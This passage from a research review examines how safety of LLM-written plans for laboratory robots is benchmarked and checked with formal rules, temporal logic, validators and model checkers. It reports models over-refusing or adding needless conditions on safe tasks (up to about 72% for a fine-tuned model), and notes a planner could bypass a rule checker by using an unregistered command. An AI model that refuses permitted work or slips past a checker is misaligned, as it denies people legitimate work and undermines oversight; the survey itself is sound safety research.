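Son and colleagues show this with SAFEL, their evaluation of 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. They first asked the models whether to accept or refuse a request. OpenAI's o1 refused 96.3% of the harmful requests, and every model accepted all the harmless ones. The researchers then asked for plans for harmless requests with a hidden hazard. The best model, again o1, produced a safe and complete plan for 44.75% of these. Its most common failure, in 34% of all its plans, was omitting a necessary step. Another 12.25% had notation errors, which are weak evidence about safety. Llama 3.2 3B refused 99.1% of the harmful requests but wrote no successful plans. Malicious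 users may also disguise harmful instructions, and resistance to this needs separate tests.

SafeAgentBench, published in 2024, has 750 tasks covering requests, plans and simulated runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the best system in its tests refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. Son and colleagues' much higher refusal rates may be partly due to their direct question, which made it clear to the model that it could refuse.

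Benchmarks that run the plan differ in when they check for harm. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) checked the state at the end of 150 household tasks, for example whether the toaster was off. This catches hazards that remain at the end but misses those that arose and passed during the task. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) checked for hazards before every action and at the end. *SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tied each safety condition to the action it must come before. For example, a robot might have to take a vase off a tray before moving the tray.

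*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests single decisions instead of whole plans. The model is given an image or a short series of frames and chooses to proceed, proceed under stated constraints, refuse or ask a question. When given a series, it can also choose to recover from a failure or call a person. An answer counts as correct only if the choice, the explanation of the risk and the next action all pass.

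| Benchmark | What it judges | Who judges | A leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Request, plan and simulated run | Simulator and language model | Best system in 2024: refused 10% of detailed hazardous tasks |
| SAFEL, from Son and colleagues | Request and plan, separately | Program | o1: 44.75% of plans safe and complete |
| DESPITE, from Zhang and colleagues | Plan | Program | GPT-5, high reasoning: safe plans for 81.0% of hard tasks |
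| VestaBench, from Sadhu and colleagues | End state of a simulated run | Simulator | GPT-4.1-mini with a critic and one retry: safe in 38% of one task set and 74% of the other |
| CAPSafe, from Farag and colleagues | Single actions; every step and the end state of a simulated run | Program | Gemini 3 Pro: 78.2% of tasks completed safely |
| SafeRelBench, from Yang and colleagues | Risky steps and end state of a simulated run | Program | GPT-5.4: 73% of tasks completed, 40% completed safely |
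| EmbodiSafety, from Cui and colleagues | A decision, its reason and the next action | Program for the decision, language model for the rest | Claude Opus 5.5: 56.1% on single images, 61.5% on series |

The scores in the last column cannot be ranked because the tasks differ in length, number of hazards, and how much information the model has about the room. The scores also depend on the type of judge. A language model can assess free-text explanations, but its judgments are less reliable than a program's.

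SafeRelBench tests the most recent models among the benchmarks that run a plan, but comparisons with its control tasks need care. GPT-5.4's scores in the table come from the 248 tasks with a spatial hazard, which arises when one object is on top of, inside or close to another. On control tasks without such a hazard, GPT-5.4 completed 93%, and 65% safely. Yang and colleagues conclude that spatial relations cause many of the failures. The results for objects close together support this, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 safe in 38% of the hazard tasks and 100% of the controls. For containers, however, GPT-5.4 was safe in 34% of the hazard tasks and only 3% of the controls. The controls contain other hazards, some of which were evidently harder for the model to avoid than the spatial ones.

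### Instructions and feedback

The safety of a model's plans can vary widely with its instructions. With ordinary examples and no safety advice, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93.4% of the CAPSafe tasks but only 35.8% safely. Safe completion rose to 78.2% when Farag and colleagues added examples of safe plans, a list of safety guidelines, and a request to review the plan for hazards before submitting it. Sun and colleagues also got much worse results when they removed the safety rules from the instructions. A laboratory should therefore give its planner the relevant rules and test it with the instructions it will use in practice.

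Even with better instructions, the open model Qwen3-32B rose from 15.6% to only 31.3% at best, and the guidelines alone hardly helped it. Reviewing the plan also led some models to complete fewer tasks. With the review, GPT-5-mini's safety rate rose from 61% to 70%, but its completion rate fell from 80% to 61%, so it finished fewer tasks safely than before.

In VestaBench, GPT-4.1-mini met safety conditions more often when it got feedback during planning. When it wrote whole plans in one go, it satisfied the conditions in 8% of the larger set of 100 tasks. When it chose one action at a time and saw the simulator's response, it satisfied them in 24%. With prompts to reason between actions, criticism from the stronger GPT-4.1 and one retry, it satisfied them in 38%.

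This complicates the advice to insist on complete written plans, because a planner may need to see the results of its actions to plan well. Farag and colleagues, however, saw no significant improvement from step-by-step planning in preliminary tests. They suggest this was because their models already had a full description of the room and had little left to discover. A laboratory can probably get both feedback and a complete plan by letting the planner work step by step in a simulator and then submit the finished plan for approval.

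### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

CAPSafe most directly compares how well models answer questions about safety with how safely they plan. Farag and colleagues first asked nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, whether each of 1,000 single actions was safe, given a description of the room. Qwen3-32B was right 92.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also called 22.7% of the safe ones unsafe. The models then planned 243 household tasks in rooms with an average of 12 possible hazards. Even with all the extra help, Gemini completed only 78.2% of the tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%.

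Farag and colleagues read this as evidence that models can recognise hazards but struggle to act on that knowledge throughout a long plan. But some of the gap is expected because a long plan gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions. If it handled each of 12 hazards correctly with that probability, independently of the others, it would avoid all of them in only about 36% of tasks. With safety examples and guidelines, it avoided all hazards in about half the tasks. The same calculation for Gemini gives 91%, and its best result was 85%. The calculation is rough because a plan may avoid some hazards by luck, but it shows that a model can score above 90% on single questions and still fail most long plans without any special weakness in planning.

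Planning demands more of a model than answering a question about an action, because the question identifies the action to check. A planner has to identify the hazard unprompted, choose a precaution, find a command that carries it out and place that command before the risky step. In EmbodiSafety, among the series in which the robot should have continued under constraints, GPT-6 Astra failed at the next part of the task in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the right risk.

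Questions about hazards are still useful for screening planners. In LABSHIELD, the models that identified more of the unsafe factors also judged high-risk tasks better. An approver can reasonably rule out a planner that does badly on such questions, because a model that misses a hazard when asked about it is unlikely to plan around it. A planner that does well still needs to have its plans tested.

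In CAPSafe, 62% of the tasks that Gemini finished unsafely after reviewing its plan had only hazards left at the end, such as an open cabinet or a burner still on. This suggests that a checker should look for such omissions, which DESPITE's danger counter does not record.

### The newest models

EmbodiSafety includes models from the second half of 2026, and they do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models that stood out in DESPITE. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40.8% of the decisions on single images entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 56.1%, GPT-6 Astra 55.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 51.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 50.3%. Progress was less even on the series of frames, where the older GPT-5.5 scored 60.9% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%.

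Few of the newest models' mistakes involved going ahead when they should not have. When a task called for refusing, asking a question, adding a constraint or involving a person, Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead without doing so in 4.6% of the single images and 3.4% of the series. When it could safely have gone ahead, it held back or added conditions in 49.2% of the single images and 42.1% of the series. At least on tasks like these, a laboratory that used such a model would see more needless interruptions than dangerous decisions.

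These results have some limitations. The images come from a video generator, since staging real accidents would be dangerous. GPT-5.6 wrote the scenarios and the first version of the answers, and GPT-6 Astra helped check them, which may favour OpenAI's models. The benchmark also tests one decision at a time, so it does not show whether a model that makes a good first decision also writes a safe 20-step plan.

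Cui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on safety examples from a collection of 40,000. Its score on single images rose from 37.3% to 52.2%, close to Claude Opus 5.5's score. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that training matters more than size, although the same team made both the training examples and the test. The trained model never simply went ahead in a series that called for intervention, but it held back in 71.9% of the series where it could safely have continued, up from 47.4% before training.

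## Turning a safety protocol into rules a program can check

Most safety protocols are written in prose, which a program cannot test directly. Converting one into rules takes four steps: collecting the requirements, naming the state variables they depend on, writing each requirement as a precondition, threshold or ordering rule, and finding out which variables the software can observe. This section's main example is RABIT, a tool that Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. They designed it for scripts written by people, but its rules apply equally to scripts generated by a language model, because a command does the same thing either way.

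### Collecting the requirements

Wattoo and colleagues took their rules from three sources. They first looked for patterns in three months of recorded commands from the Hein Lab, such as a door always opening before an arm went in. They then consulted the lab's researchers, who stressed avoiding collisions with equipment or people and never letting a hotplate exceed its temperature limit. Finally, they searched existing scripts for explicit checks, such as a line that stops the dosing device from adding more than 10 mg.

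Each source can miss things. Recorded commands show what people did, but not whether they did it as a precaution or out of habit. They also lack precautions against mistakes that a language model might make but nobody at the laboratory would. Researchers tend to remember the accidents they have seen, and checks in scripts cover only what one programmer thought of. When a rule drawn from the recorded commands differed from the researchers' rule, the team used the researchers' rule.

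The result was 11 general rules, meant for most self-driving laboratories, and four specific to the Hein Lab. One general rule is "Robot arm cannot move into a device whose door is closed". Others forbid closing a door on an arm, heating or stirring an empty container, and transferring a substance between containers while either has a stopper on it. The Hein Lab's rules require that solid be added to a container before liquid, and that the container hold both before it goes into the centrifuge. The container must also have a stopper on it, and a red dot on the centrifuge must face north.

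Fifteen rules are few for a room full of equipment. For example, a centrifuge normally needs a counterweight opposite the sample, and none of the rules covers this. The Hein Lab may handle it in some other way, but a laboratory that copied the list would have to add a rule for it.

### Naming the variables and finding out which are observable

RABIT sorts equipment into four types. A container holds a substance, a robot arm moves objects, a dosing system adds substances to containers, and an action device performs an action such as heating, stirring or shaking while it is switched on. Each type has its own variables and actions, so a laboratory that buys a second hotplate can register it as an action device and reuse the existing rules. On a visit to another laboratory at the same university, the team could fit most of the equipment into these types, but an X-ray instrument was awkward because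 it would have to count as several action devices.

The table shows how some of the requirements turn into rules. The last column is partly an inference from how RABIT works.

| Requirement | Variable | Form of the rule | How the software knows the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door before the arm goes in | Door open or closed | Precondition | The device's status |
| Keep the hotplate below its limit | Requested temperature | Threshold | The command itself |
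| Add solid before liquid | Whether the vial contains solid | Ordering rule, stored as a precondition | Earlier commands |
| Pick up an object only with an empty gripper | Whether the gripper holds something | Precondition | Earlier commands |
| Keep the arm away from people | Where people are | No rule | Nothing measures it |

The rule that solid must be added before liquid is about order, but it becomes an ordinary precondition for adding liquid if the state records whether the vial contains solid. Many ordering rules can be simplified this way.

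The rulebase represents the door and the gripper in a similar way, but RABIT has better evidence about the door. It queries the devices after every command, so it can detect a door that failed to open, but it has no pressure sensor or camera to show whether the gripper holds a vial. If the gripper closes on nothing, the gripper's variable still changes to 1, and RABIT applies its later rules as if the vial were there. The researchers also wanted to protect people nearby, but RABIT has no information about people. The second laboratory had used safety sensors but stopped using them because of false alarms and malfunctions.

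An approver should ask for each rule's variable to be labelled as measured, inferred from commands or unobserved. An inferred value is reliable only while the equipment follows the commands correctly. An unobserved value has to be supplied by a sensor or a person.

Entering this information can take hours. In an informal pilot, one Hein Lab researcher had 30 minutes of training and then spent about three hours entering the devices and one custom rule. Wattoo and colleagues needed about four more hours to debug the entries before a workflow would run. The researcher had typed a minus sign instead of a plus in one location's coordinates, so the rules about where an arm may move, though correct, would have protected the wrong spot. The researcher could not have done the set-up without help but expected maintenance to be fairly simple. The pilot had only one participant, so these times are a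 rough guide.

The pilot also showed that RABIT accepts only one command for each action, so the researcher had to choose between two commands for dosing liquid with the syringe pump. This limit matters more for generated scripts. People in the laboratory can agree to use the registered command, but a planner that finds the other one in the pump's documentation could presumably use it without triggering the rule.

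### Linear temporal logic

A precondition can block an action because of what has happened so far, but it cannot require something to happen later, such as switching off a hotplate. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both kinds of rule. It combines statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the door is closed", with operators that describe when those statements are true in a sequence of states.

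| Symbol | Name | When it is true in a given state |
|---|---|---|
| G p | Always p | p is true in this state and every later one |
| F p | Eventually p | p is true in this state or some later one |
| X p | Next p | p is true in the next state |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that |

Formulas also use ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or", and → for "if … then". Three laboratory requirements can then look like this.

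The dosing device must never run with its door open:

G(dosing → door_closed)

The vial must not contain liquid until it contains solid:

¬liquid U solid

The hotplate must be off within ten minutes of being switched on:

G(hotplate_on → F[0,10] ¬hotplate_on)

To test the dosing formula, a program searches the plan's states for one in which the device is dosing and the door is open. For the hotplate formula, it searches for a state in which the hotplate is on and stays on for the next ten minutes. Ordinary LTL doesn't measure elapsed time, so F alone would let the hotplate stay on for a week before it is turned off. The time limit in brackets comes from an extension called metric temporal logic. It works only if each state has a timestamp, because a program that only numbers the states could treat ten minutes as ten actions.

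LTL's standard definitions also assume an endless sequence of states, but a plan ends. The usual solution is to require every "eventually" to come true by the last state. A plan that ends with the hotplate on then fails, even if someone intends to switch it off later.

### How a plausible translation can be wrong

The formula for solid and liquid already contains a mistake. "Until" requires the solid to arrive at some point, so a plan that only moves an empty vial to another slot breaks the rule. The correct version adds an alternative for plans that never use liquid:

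(¬liquid U solid) ∨ G ¬liquid

This mistake causes only false alarms. A similar formula can let a dangerous plan through. Suppose the protocol forbids putting a vial in the centrifuge before it has a stopper, and someone writes:

¬in_centrifuge U stoppered

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues), a system that writes plans for drones and robot arms, uses this pattern for instructions such as not visiting the black room before the orange one. The pattern works for rooms because a visit can't be undone, but a stopper can be removed. A plan that puts the stopper on, removes it to add solvent and then spins the open vial satisfies the formula. The protocol needs G(in_centrifuge → stoppered), which requires the stopper to be on the whole time the vial is in the centrifuge.

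Specialists can also write formulas that go wrong. In SENTINEL, Zhan and colleagues express the requirement that a robot picks up a knife, cuts and puts the knife down as:

G(KnifeHeld → X Cut) and G(Cut → X KnifeDown)

The rule works if KnifeHeld means the moment the robot picks up the knife, provided the robot cuts immediately. The more natural reading is that the knife is in the robot's hand, and under that reading no robot can comply. The knife is still in its hand during the cut, so the next state would have to include both another cut and a knife that is down. Whoever names the variables should record whether each one stands for an event or a lasting condition.

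Sometimes an English sentence has no single correct translation into a formal rule. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step, in the next one or at any later time. A laboratory rule that an alarm "is followed by" a shutdown is ambiguous in the same way, and the difference could be serious.

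Rules can also conflict with each other. LTLGuard, a set of tools, uses small language models to translate requirements into formulas, then checks whether any sequence of states could satisfy all of them. If none could, it shows the engineer which requirements conflict. The check should also include the plan's goal, which can conflict with a rule. In an example cooking task from Zhan and colleagues, the goal requires an oven to be on, but a rule requires any oven that is on to be turned off eventually, so a plan that stops once it reaches the goal breaks the rule.

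### How well language models translate requirements

Few laboratories employ anyone who can write temporal logic, but a language model could write the rules instead. Published accuracy ranges from below 30% to above 95%, mostly because the tests differ.

The high accuracy scores for translating instructions into formulas come from tests on tidy sentences. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports accuracy between 94.5% and 96.7% on three academic benchmarks, where the formulas are short and use abstract placeholders instead of real equipment. Wu and colleagues trained a model on 22,662 pairs of instructions and formulas, and it translated 88.4% of new drone instructions correctly. They then had a language model paraphrase each instruction 20 times, generated ten formulas from each paraphrase, grouped the logically equivalent formulas and kept the largest group. This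 raised accuracy to 98.0% on the drone instructions and from 87.4% to 95.2% on instructions for a robot arm.

Voting removes occasional errors but not a misreading that most of the paraphrases share. A program also produced these test sentences by translating formulas into English, so each had one correct answer, which is not guaranteed for sentences in a safety protocol.

The low score comes from *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which tested translation in context. Its system produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 27.8% of the time. Older general models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 7% and 15%. The system's automatic checks covered grammar and ruled out formulas that are impossible or trivial to satisfy. 86.2% of its formulas passed these checks, so at least two-thirds of those that passed were wrong. The fact that software can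 parse a formula is therefore almost no evidence to a laboratory that the rule is right.

Newer models probably do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements from real software specifications to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that such models, without special training, are becoming useful assistants for partly automated translation. This is encouraging, but 15 requirements is a small sample, and none came from a laboratory's safety protocol.

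A language model can translate the plan instead of the rules. *VerifyLLM* (2025) converts a robot's plan into LTL and has a language model review it for missing or misplaced steps. The translation may help the reviewer, but a language model still decides the verdict, rather than a program applying fixed rules.

### SENTINEL: from the wording of a rule to the robot's movements

SENTINEL traces safety rules through translation, planning and simulated execution, which Zhan and colleagues call the semantic, plan and trajectory levels. The rules start from a database, compiled by people, that gives household objects labels such as "liquid", "dangerous appliance" and "sophisticated electronics". A template such as "never put a liquid next to sophisticated electronics" then produces a rule for every matching pair of objects in the room. Laboratories could similarly label reagents as flammable or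 oxidising, so that one template covers every bottle with the relevant label.

A language model translates each rule from English into linear temporal logic (LTL). A program then compares the meaning of the model's formula with that of the reference formula by looking for a sequence of states that satisfies one but not the other. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas are equivalent, even if they are written differently.

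For tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, the model writes its plan as a series of intermediate states. A program checks these states against the LTL rules and separately searches for actions that connect them.

At the trajectory level, the model turns its plan into detailed actions, and a more physical simulator carries them out. The same instructions can lead to different actions, so the team ran each task five times and merged the runs into a tree. They checked the tree with computation tree logic, which adds "on every path" and "on some path" to the operators above. A rule might require that on every path, a stove that is on is eventually turned off. "Every path" covers only the sampled paths, so an accident that happens once in a hundred runs could easily be missing.

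The table gives results for the four models tested at all three levels, with the rules supplied in LTL for the last three columns.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that reach the goal safely | Runs without a violation | Runs that also reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
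| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 67.7% | 10.3% | 3.7% |

All four models translated at least 94% of the ordering rules correctly. They did much worse on rules about states that must never occur, where GPT-5 got only 36.7% right. Conditional prohibitions, such as keeping paper away from a stove while it is on, were the hardest. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping track of the condition. The reference formulas may also be part of the reason. One English rule forbids *placing* a fire source next to something flammable while it is on, but its formula forbids the two from *being* next to each other. A model that translated the English literally would be marked wrong. GPT-5 translated 99.3% of the ordering rules correctly, so the notation was probably not its problem.

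Models that translated rules better also wrote safer plans. Giving the models the rules helped, slightly more in LTL than in English. DeepSeek produced safe, successful plans 78.2% of the time without rules, 84.1% with rules in English and 88.8% with rules in LTL. For Claude, the gain from English to LTL was less than one percentage point. A laboratory that already has formal rules might as well give them to its planner, but this use alone would hardly justify writing them.

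The percentages in the last two columns drop sharply for several reasons. Some accidents appear only once a robot moves. In one run, the plan looked safe, but the robot hit an overhead cabinet with the wine bottle it was holding while trying to open the door. However, these runs also used a different simulator and different tasks, and the researchers had placed hazards by hand along paths the robot had taken earlier. The low percentages show that checking the plan misses physical hazards, but they overstate how often ordinary runs would go wrong. SENTINEL also defines rules with time limits but doesn't test any, so it provides no evidence on requirements like the ten-minute hotplate requirement.

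### Revising rules from labelled runs

Rules also need updating as laboratories buy new equipment and planners change. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that revises experts' rules using records of earlier runs that a person has labelled safe or unsafe. The program builds rules from a fixed list of 16 to 24 true-or-false tests, such as whether a robot is carrying liquid or is near a danger zone.

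The program applies the current rules to the runs and collects the mistakes. It then searches for the smallest combination of tests that is true of the unsafe runs the rules missed and false of the safe runs they flagged. From these tests it generates possible edits, which add a condition, add an exception, drop a condition or add a new rule. It keeps the edit that most improves the overall score, then repeats. In a software example, the program adds an exception for temporary files to a rule that blocks all file deletions, then adds a rule for a deletion command that the original did not cover.

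On 100 runs of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe, the experts' rules raised no false alarms but missed 35 unsafe runs. After five rounds of revision, the rules missed three and raised four false alarms. These figures seem to include the runs the program learned from, since they cover all 52 unsafe ones. In a test on the 30% of runs not used for learning, the revised rules missed about 11% of the unsafe runs, and a fifth of their alarms were false. That is far better than the original rules, but the test used only about 30 runs.

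AutoSpec chooses its edits mainly by F1, a score that gives equal weight to catching unsafe runs and avoiding false alarms. This is a concern for hazardous work, where a missed toxic release is much worse than a needless pause. Nine safe runs might be enough to make AutoSpec add an exception that removes protection against a rare accident. It also needs examples of unsafe runs, which a laboratory should collect in simulators, not at the bench. It can only use the tests on its list, so no amount of data would lead it to a rule about ventilation if nothing records the airflow.

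The revised rules are readable. Ten people who develop or deploy machine-learning systems, none of them safety officers, could see which test had triggered an alarm and propose a specific change. They rated their trust in the rules at 4.80 out of 5, compared with 2.77 for a language model that classified the same runs.

### Requirements that resist formalisation

Safety protocols typically include instructions such as "use adequate ventilation", but no variable corresponds to "adequate", which depends on the substance, the amount, the temperature and the room. A program can instead check, for example, that the fume hood is on, its sash is below a marked height and its airflow is above a set minimum. A plan can meet all these conditions and still release more vapour than the hood can remove.

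One way to narrow the gap is to list the substances and maximum amounts that a safety officer has approved for each hood, and reject anything outside the list. This will block some harmless experiments. Another way is to add a variable that only a person can set, such as ventilation_confirmed, and make it a precondition of opening the bottle. The program then checks only that someone has made the judgement. The confirmation should expire when the plan or the room changes, or people will soon give it from habit.

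Words such as "carefully", "promptly" and "if necessary" also need definitions that a program can check. "Promptly" can become a time limit in minutes if someone is willing to set one. "Carefully" may have to go on a list of requirements the checker does not cover, and the approver should see that list next to every "safe" verdict.

### Who should approve the rules

Andresel and colleagues keep an engineer in the process because there is no authoritative answer to check a translation against. For a laboratory, one engineer is probably not enough. The person responsible for the safety protocol knows what a rule is for, and the person who runs the equipment knows whether "door closed" is measured by a sensor or assumed. Both should sign off on the translation. The person who runs the equipment should also sign off on the device settings, because a single minus sign caused a problem in RABIT's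 pilot.

Most safety officers cannot read LTL, and the model that wrote a formula may repeat its mistake when explaining it. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest pairing such explanations with timelines that show when each condition has to hold. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a system that generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user sequences of events on which those readings differ. Judging these sequences is probably the best use of an expert's time, because an expert doesn't need to know LTL's U operator to see that a vial whose stopper has come off should not go into the centrifuge.

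Automatic revisions should go through the same approval, especially when they add an exception or drop a condition. The reviewer should see which earlier runs the old version would have stopped but the new one would allow.

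## Checking a plan without running it

Once a laboratory has approved its rules, a checker can apply them to a written plan before any equipment moves. The eight-step plan from the first section is a good test because Wattoo and colleagues published RABIT's rules for the same kind of equipment.

### Tracing the example plan

The trace assumes that the vial starts empty and has no stopper. It also assumes that the centrifuge faces the right way, runs at a preset speed, opens its own lid and closes it once the arm has left.

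Step 1 passes because the gripper is empty. Step 2 fails because the arm cannot enter a device whose door is closed. Human programmers have also left out the command that opens the Hein Lab's dosing device, and its door has broken as a result.

If the planner adds a step to open the door, steps 2 and 3 pass, but step 4 fails because the device may dose only with its door closed. Closing the door after step 3 fixes step 4 but makes step 5 fail, because the arm has to reach into the device to fetch the vial. Reopening the door after step 4 lets steps 5 and 6 pass, but step 7 then fails because the vial has no stopper. The stopper has to go on after step 6, since the rules forbid adding a substance to a stoppered vial. If the arm puts the stopper on, it must put the vial down first, because it can hold only one object at a time.

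The table shows the repaired plan, with the state after each action.

| Step | Action | Dosing device's door | Arm holds | Vial | What the rules require beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up a vial | Closed | Vial | Empty, no stopper | Gripper empty |
| Added | Open the door | Open | Vial | Empty, no stopper | Nothing |
| 2 | Place the vial in the dosing device | Open | Nothing | Empty, no stopper | Door open, gripper holding the vial |
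| 3 | Withdraw the arm | Open | Nothing | Empty, no stopper | Nothing |
| Added | Close the door | Closed | Nothing | Empty, no stopper | Arm outside the device |
| 4 | Dose 5 mg of solid | Closed | Nothing | Solid, no stopper | Door closed, no stopper |
| Added | Open the door | Open | Nothing | Solid, no stopper | Dosing finished |
| 5 | Take the vial out | Open | Vial | Solid, no stopper | Door open, gripper empty |
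| 6 | Add 2 ml of solvent | Open | Vial | Solid and liquid, no stopper | Solid in the vial, no stopper |
| Added | Put the vial down, fit a stopper, pick the vial up | Open | Vial | Solid and liquid, stopper on | Gripper empty before each pick-up |
| 7 | Place the vial in the centrifuge | Open | Nothing | Solid and liquid, stopper on | Solid and liquid in the vial, stopper on, centrifuge facing the right way |
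| 8 | Spin | Open | Nothing | Solid and liquid, stopper on | Vial inside and not empty, lid closed, speed within its limit |

The checker finds one fault at a time because a violated precondition leaves no next state to continue from. This plan needs four repairs and five passes, which are better done on paper than at the bench. RABIT checks each command just before a device receives it, so on the fourth pass it would stop the experiment while the arm was holding an open vial of solvent. Wattoo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can be dangerous when an arm is holding a volatile substance.

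The repaired plan passes every rule but is still a bad plan. It spins a single vial with no counterweight opposite, which can damage the centrifuge. It also ends with the dosing device's door open, because the rules require a closed door only while the device is running. An approver who includes "doors closed" in the goal will catch the open door. The checker won't detect the missing counterweight until someone writes a rule requiring one.

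### Checking the notation and the equipment list

A program can trace a plan only if the plan is written in a form the program can parse. *Large language models for chemistry robotics* (Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes CLAIRify, a system that translates written instructions for chemistry experiments into XDL, a formal language for chemical procedures. A GPT-3.5 model writes the XDL, and a conventional program, the verifier, checks it. The verifier checks that the text is well formed, that each action exists in XDL, that each action has all its required parameters and no forbidden ones, and that the plan declares every container and reagent it uses. If the laboratory supplies a list of its equipment, the verifier also rejects anything not on the list.

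When the verifier finds errors, the model receives its plan back with a list of the errors and tries again, for up to ten rounds. CLAIRify produced valid plans for 105 of 108 published organic-chemistry procedures and for all 42 simple experiments with household chemicals. An older translator based on fixed patterns produced valid plans for 92 of the published procedures and none of the household experiments. These tests date from February 2023, so newer models would probably need fewer corrections.

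The organic procedures went through the verifier 2.6 times on average, and almost half of the errors it caught in them were missing parameters. Step 8 of the example plan has the same fault, apart from the assumption about a preset speed, because "Spin" gives neither a speed nor a time. In the household experiments, where the model had to work with a short equipment list, the most common error was using an undeclared item.

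A valid plan can still contain serious mistakes. When chemists read the plans, they found containers that the robot would reuse without washing. An instruction to wash a product twice with 10 ml often became a single wash. If the instructions gave no volume, the model sometimes wrote 0 ml, which has the right form but makes no sense. A verifier that requires a value may cause a planner to invent one, so it is probably better to allow "not specified" and have a person fill in the number.

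CLAIRify's verifier does not track the state, so it would accept the example plan with the door closed. It also has no information about what the arm can reach. Yoshikawa and colleagues therefore pass valid plans to motion-planning software, which searches for a path that keeps beakers upright. The software succeeded 97% of the time for an arm with eight joints and 84% of the time for one with seven, so the same valid plan may be possible on one robot but not on another.

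### Symbolic plan validators

A symbolic plan validator automates the trace in the table. It reports the first step that fails and the fact that was missing. If every step succeeds, it checks whether the final state meets the goal. Howey, Long and Fox presented one such validator, VAL, in 2004. It checks plans written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and can also handle continuous effects.

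Validation is fast because the program follows only one sequence of states. RABIT's rule check adds about 0.03 seconds to a command when it runs without a simulator. Repeating the validation gives the same verdict, which an engineer can confirm by hand.

Describing the equipment is the hard part. *VerifyLLM* notes that classical validators often work poorly in complex domains and cannot use common-sense knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, a validator can detect a dangerous mixture only if the state records what is in each container and a rule lists the combinations to avoid. Setty and colleagues cite BioScript, a programming language for microfluidic chips, which move tiny amounts of liquid through channels. BioScript's software checks programs for unsafe chemical mixing before they run, but it does not cover full-sized laboratory equipment.

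### Model checking for programs with branches

A validator needs a fixed list of actions, but many planners write programs with loops and conditions. Such a program can do something different each time it runs, depending on what the sensors detect. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, check all the possible runs together, in four steps:

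1. GPT-4o-mini writes a program using a fixed set of functions. Some functions report a fact, such as whether a pedestrian is in view, and others make the robot act.
2. Software breaks the program into a tree of commands and converts the tree into a finite-state automaton, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them.
3. The software combines this map with a model of the surroundings in which any of the reported facts can become true or false at any moment.
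4. A model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule written in temporal logic. It either finds one, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

In one test, a wheeled robot had to turn right at an intersection under this rule:

G(pedestrian → X ¬publish_velocity)

The model checker tested two programs written by GPT-4o-mini against the rule that whenever a pedestrian is in view, the robot must not send a movement command at the next step. One program passed. The checker rejected the other with a counterexample in which the robot stops for a pedestrian, a second pedestrian arrives, and the robot drives on without looking again.

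In a second task, the robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and was allowed to ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were in the room. In the counterexample, someone answers "no" and takes the backpack, and the robot then asks the next person without checking that the backpack is still there. A tester might run this program many times without thinking to remove the backpack halfway through.

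The method can convert only program structures it has built-in rules for, so a planner would have to use only those. The number of combinations of facts doubles with each new fact, so 20 facts give about a million. Model checkers have ways to avoid listing every combination, but large programs can still be too big for them to check.

Letting any fact change at any moment also makes sense for pedestrians, but less so for laboratory equipment. A stopper does not vanish from a vial between two steps, and if the model allows this, the checker will produce counterexamples that could never happen. A laboratory would have to specify which facts can change on their own.

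Yang, Ward and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to avoid rechecking long plans. Under the theorem, if two plans each obey a rule and the hand-over between them does not break it, then running one after the other obeys it too. This holds for rules that concern a single moment or two adjacent ones, which includes all the rules in the paper, but it fails for rules that depend on events further back. Suppose a rule forbids pouring bleach into a waste container once acid has gone in. Plan A pours in acid and parks the arm. Plan B moves the arm and pours in bleach. Each plan obeys the rule on its own, and the hand-over does not break it, but running Plan B after Plan A does.

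The remedy is to record whether the container holds acid and make "no acid" a precondition for pouring bleach. Plan B then fails when checked alone, because the method considers every possible starting state, including those with acid in the container. If a laboratory doesn't track such conditions, it should check the whole sequence again when it assembles a long experiment from approved pieces.

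The team also used the model checker to train the planner, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 100 programs that had passed. Nearly all its new driving programs then passed, but adding one good example to the instructions worked about as well without fine-tuning. A pass meant only that a program obeyed the rules. A robot that never moves obeys the pedestrian rule, so training on passes could reward a planner for doing nothing unless the checker also tests the goal.

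### Blocking actions while the model plans

A checker can also guide the planner while it generates a plan. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) presents a "safety chip" for household robots that does this with any language model. A person states the rules in English, a language model translates them into temporal logic formulas, and an expert confirms the translation. Software then turns the formulas into an automaton that tracks which rules are satisfied, broken or still open.

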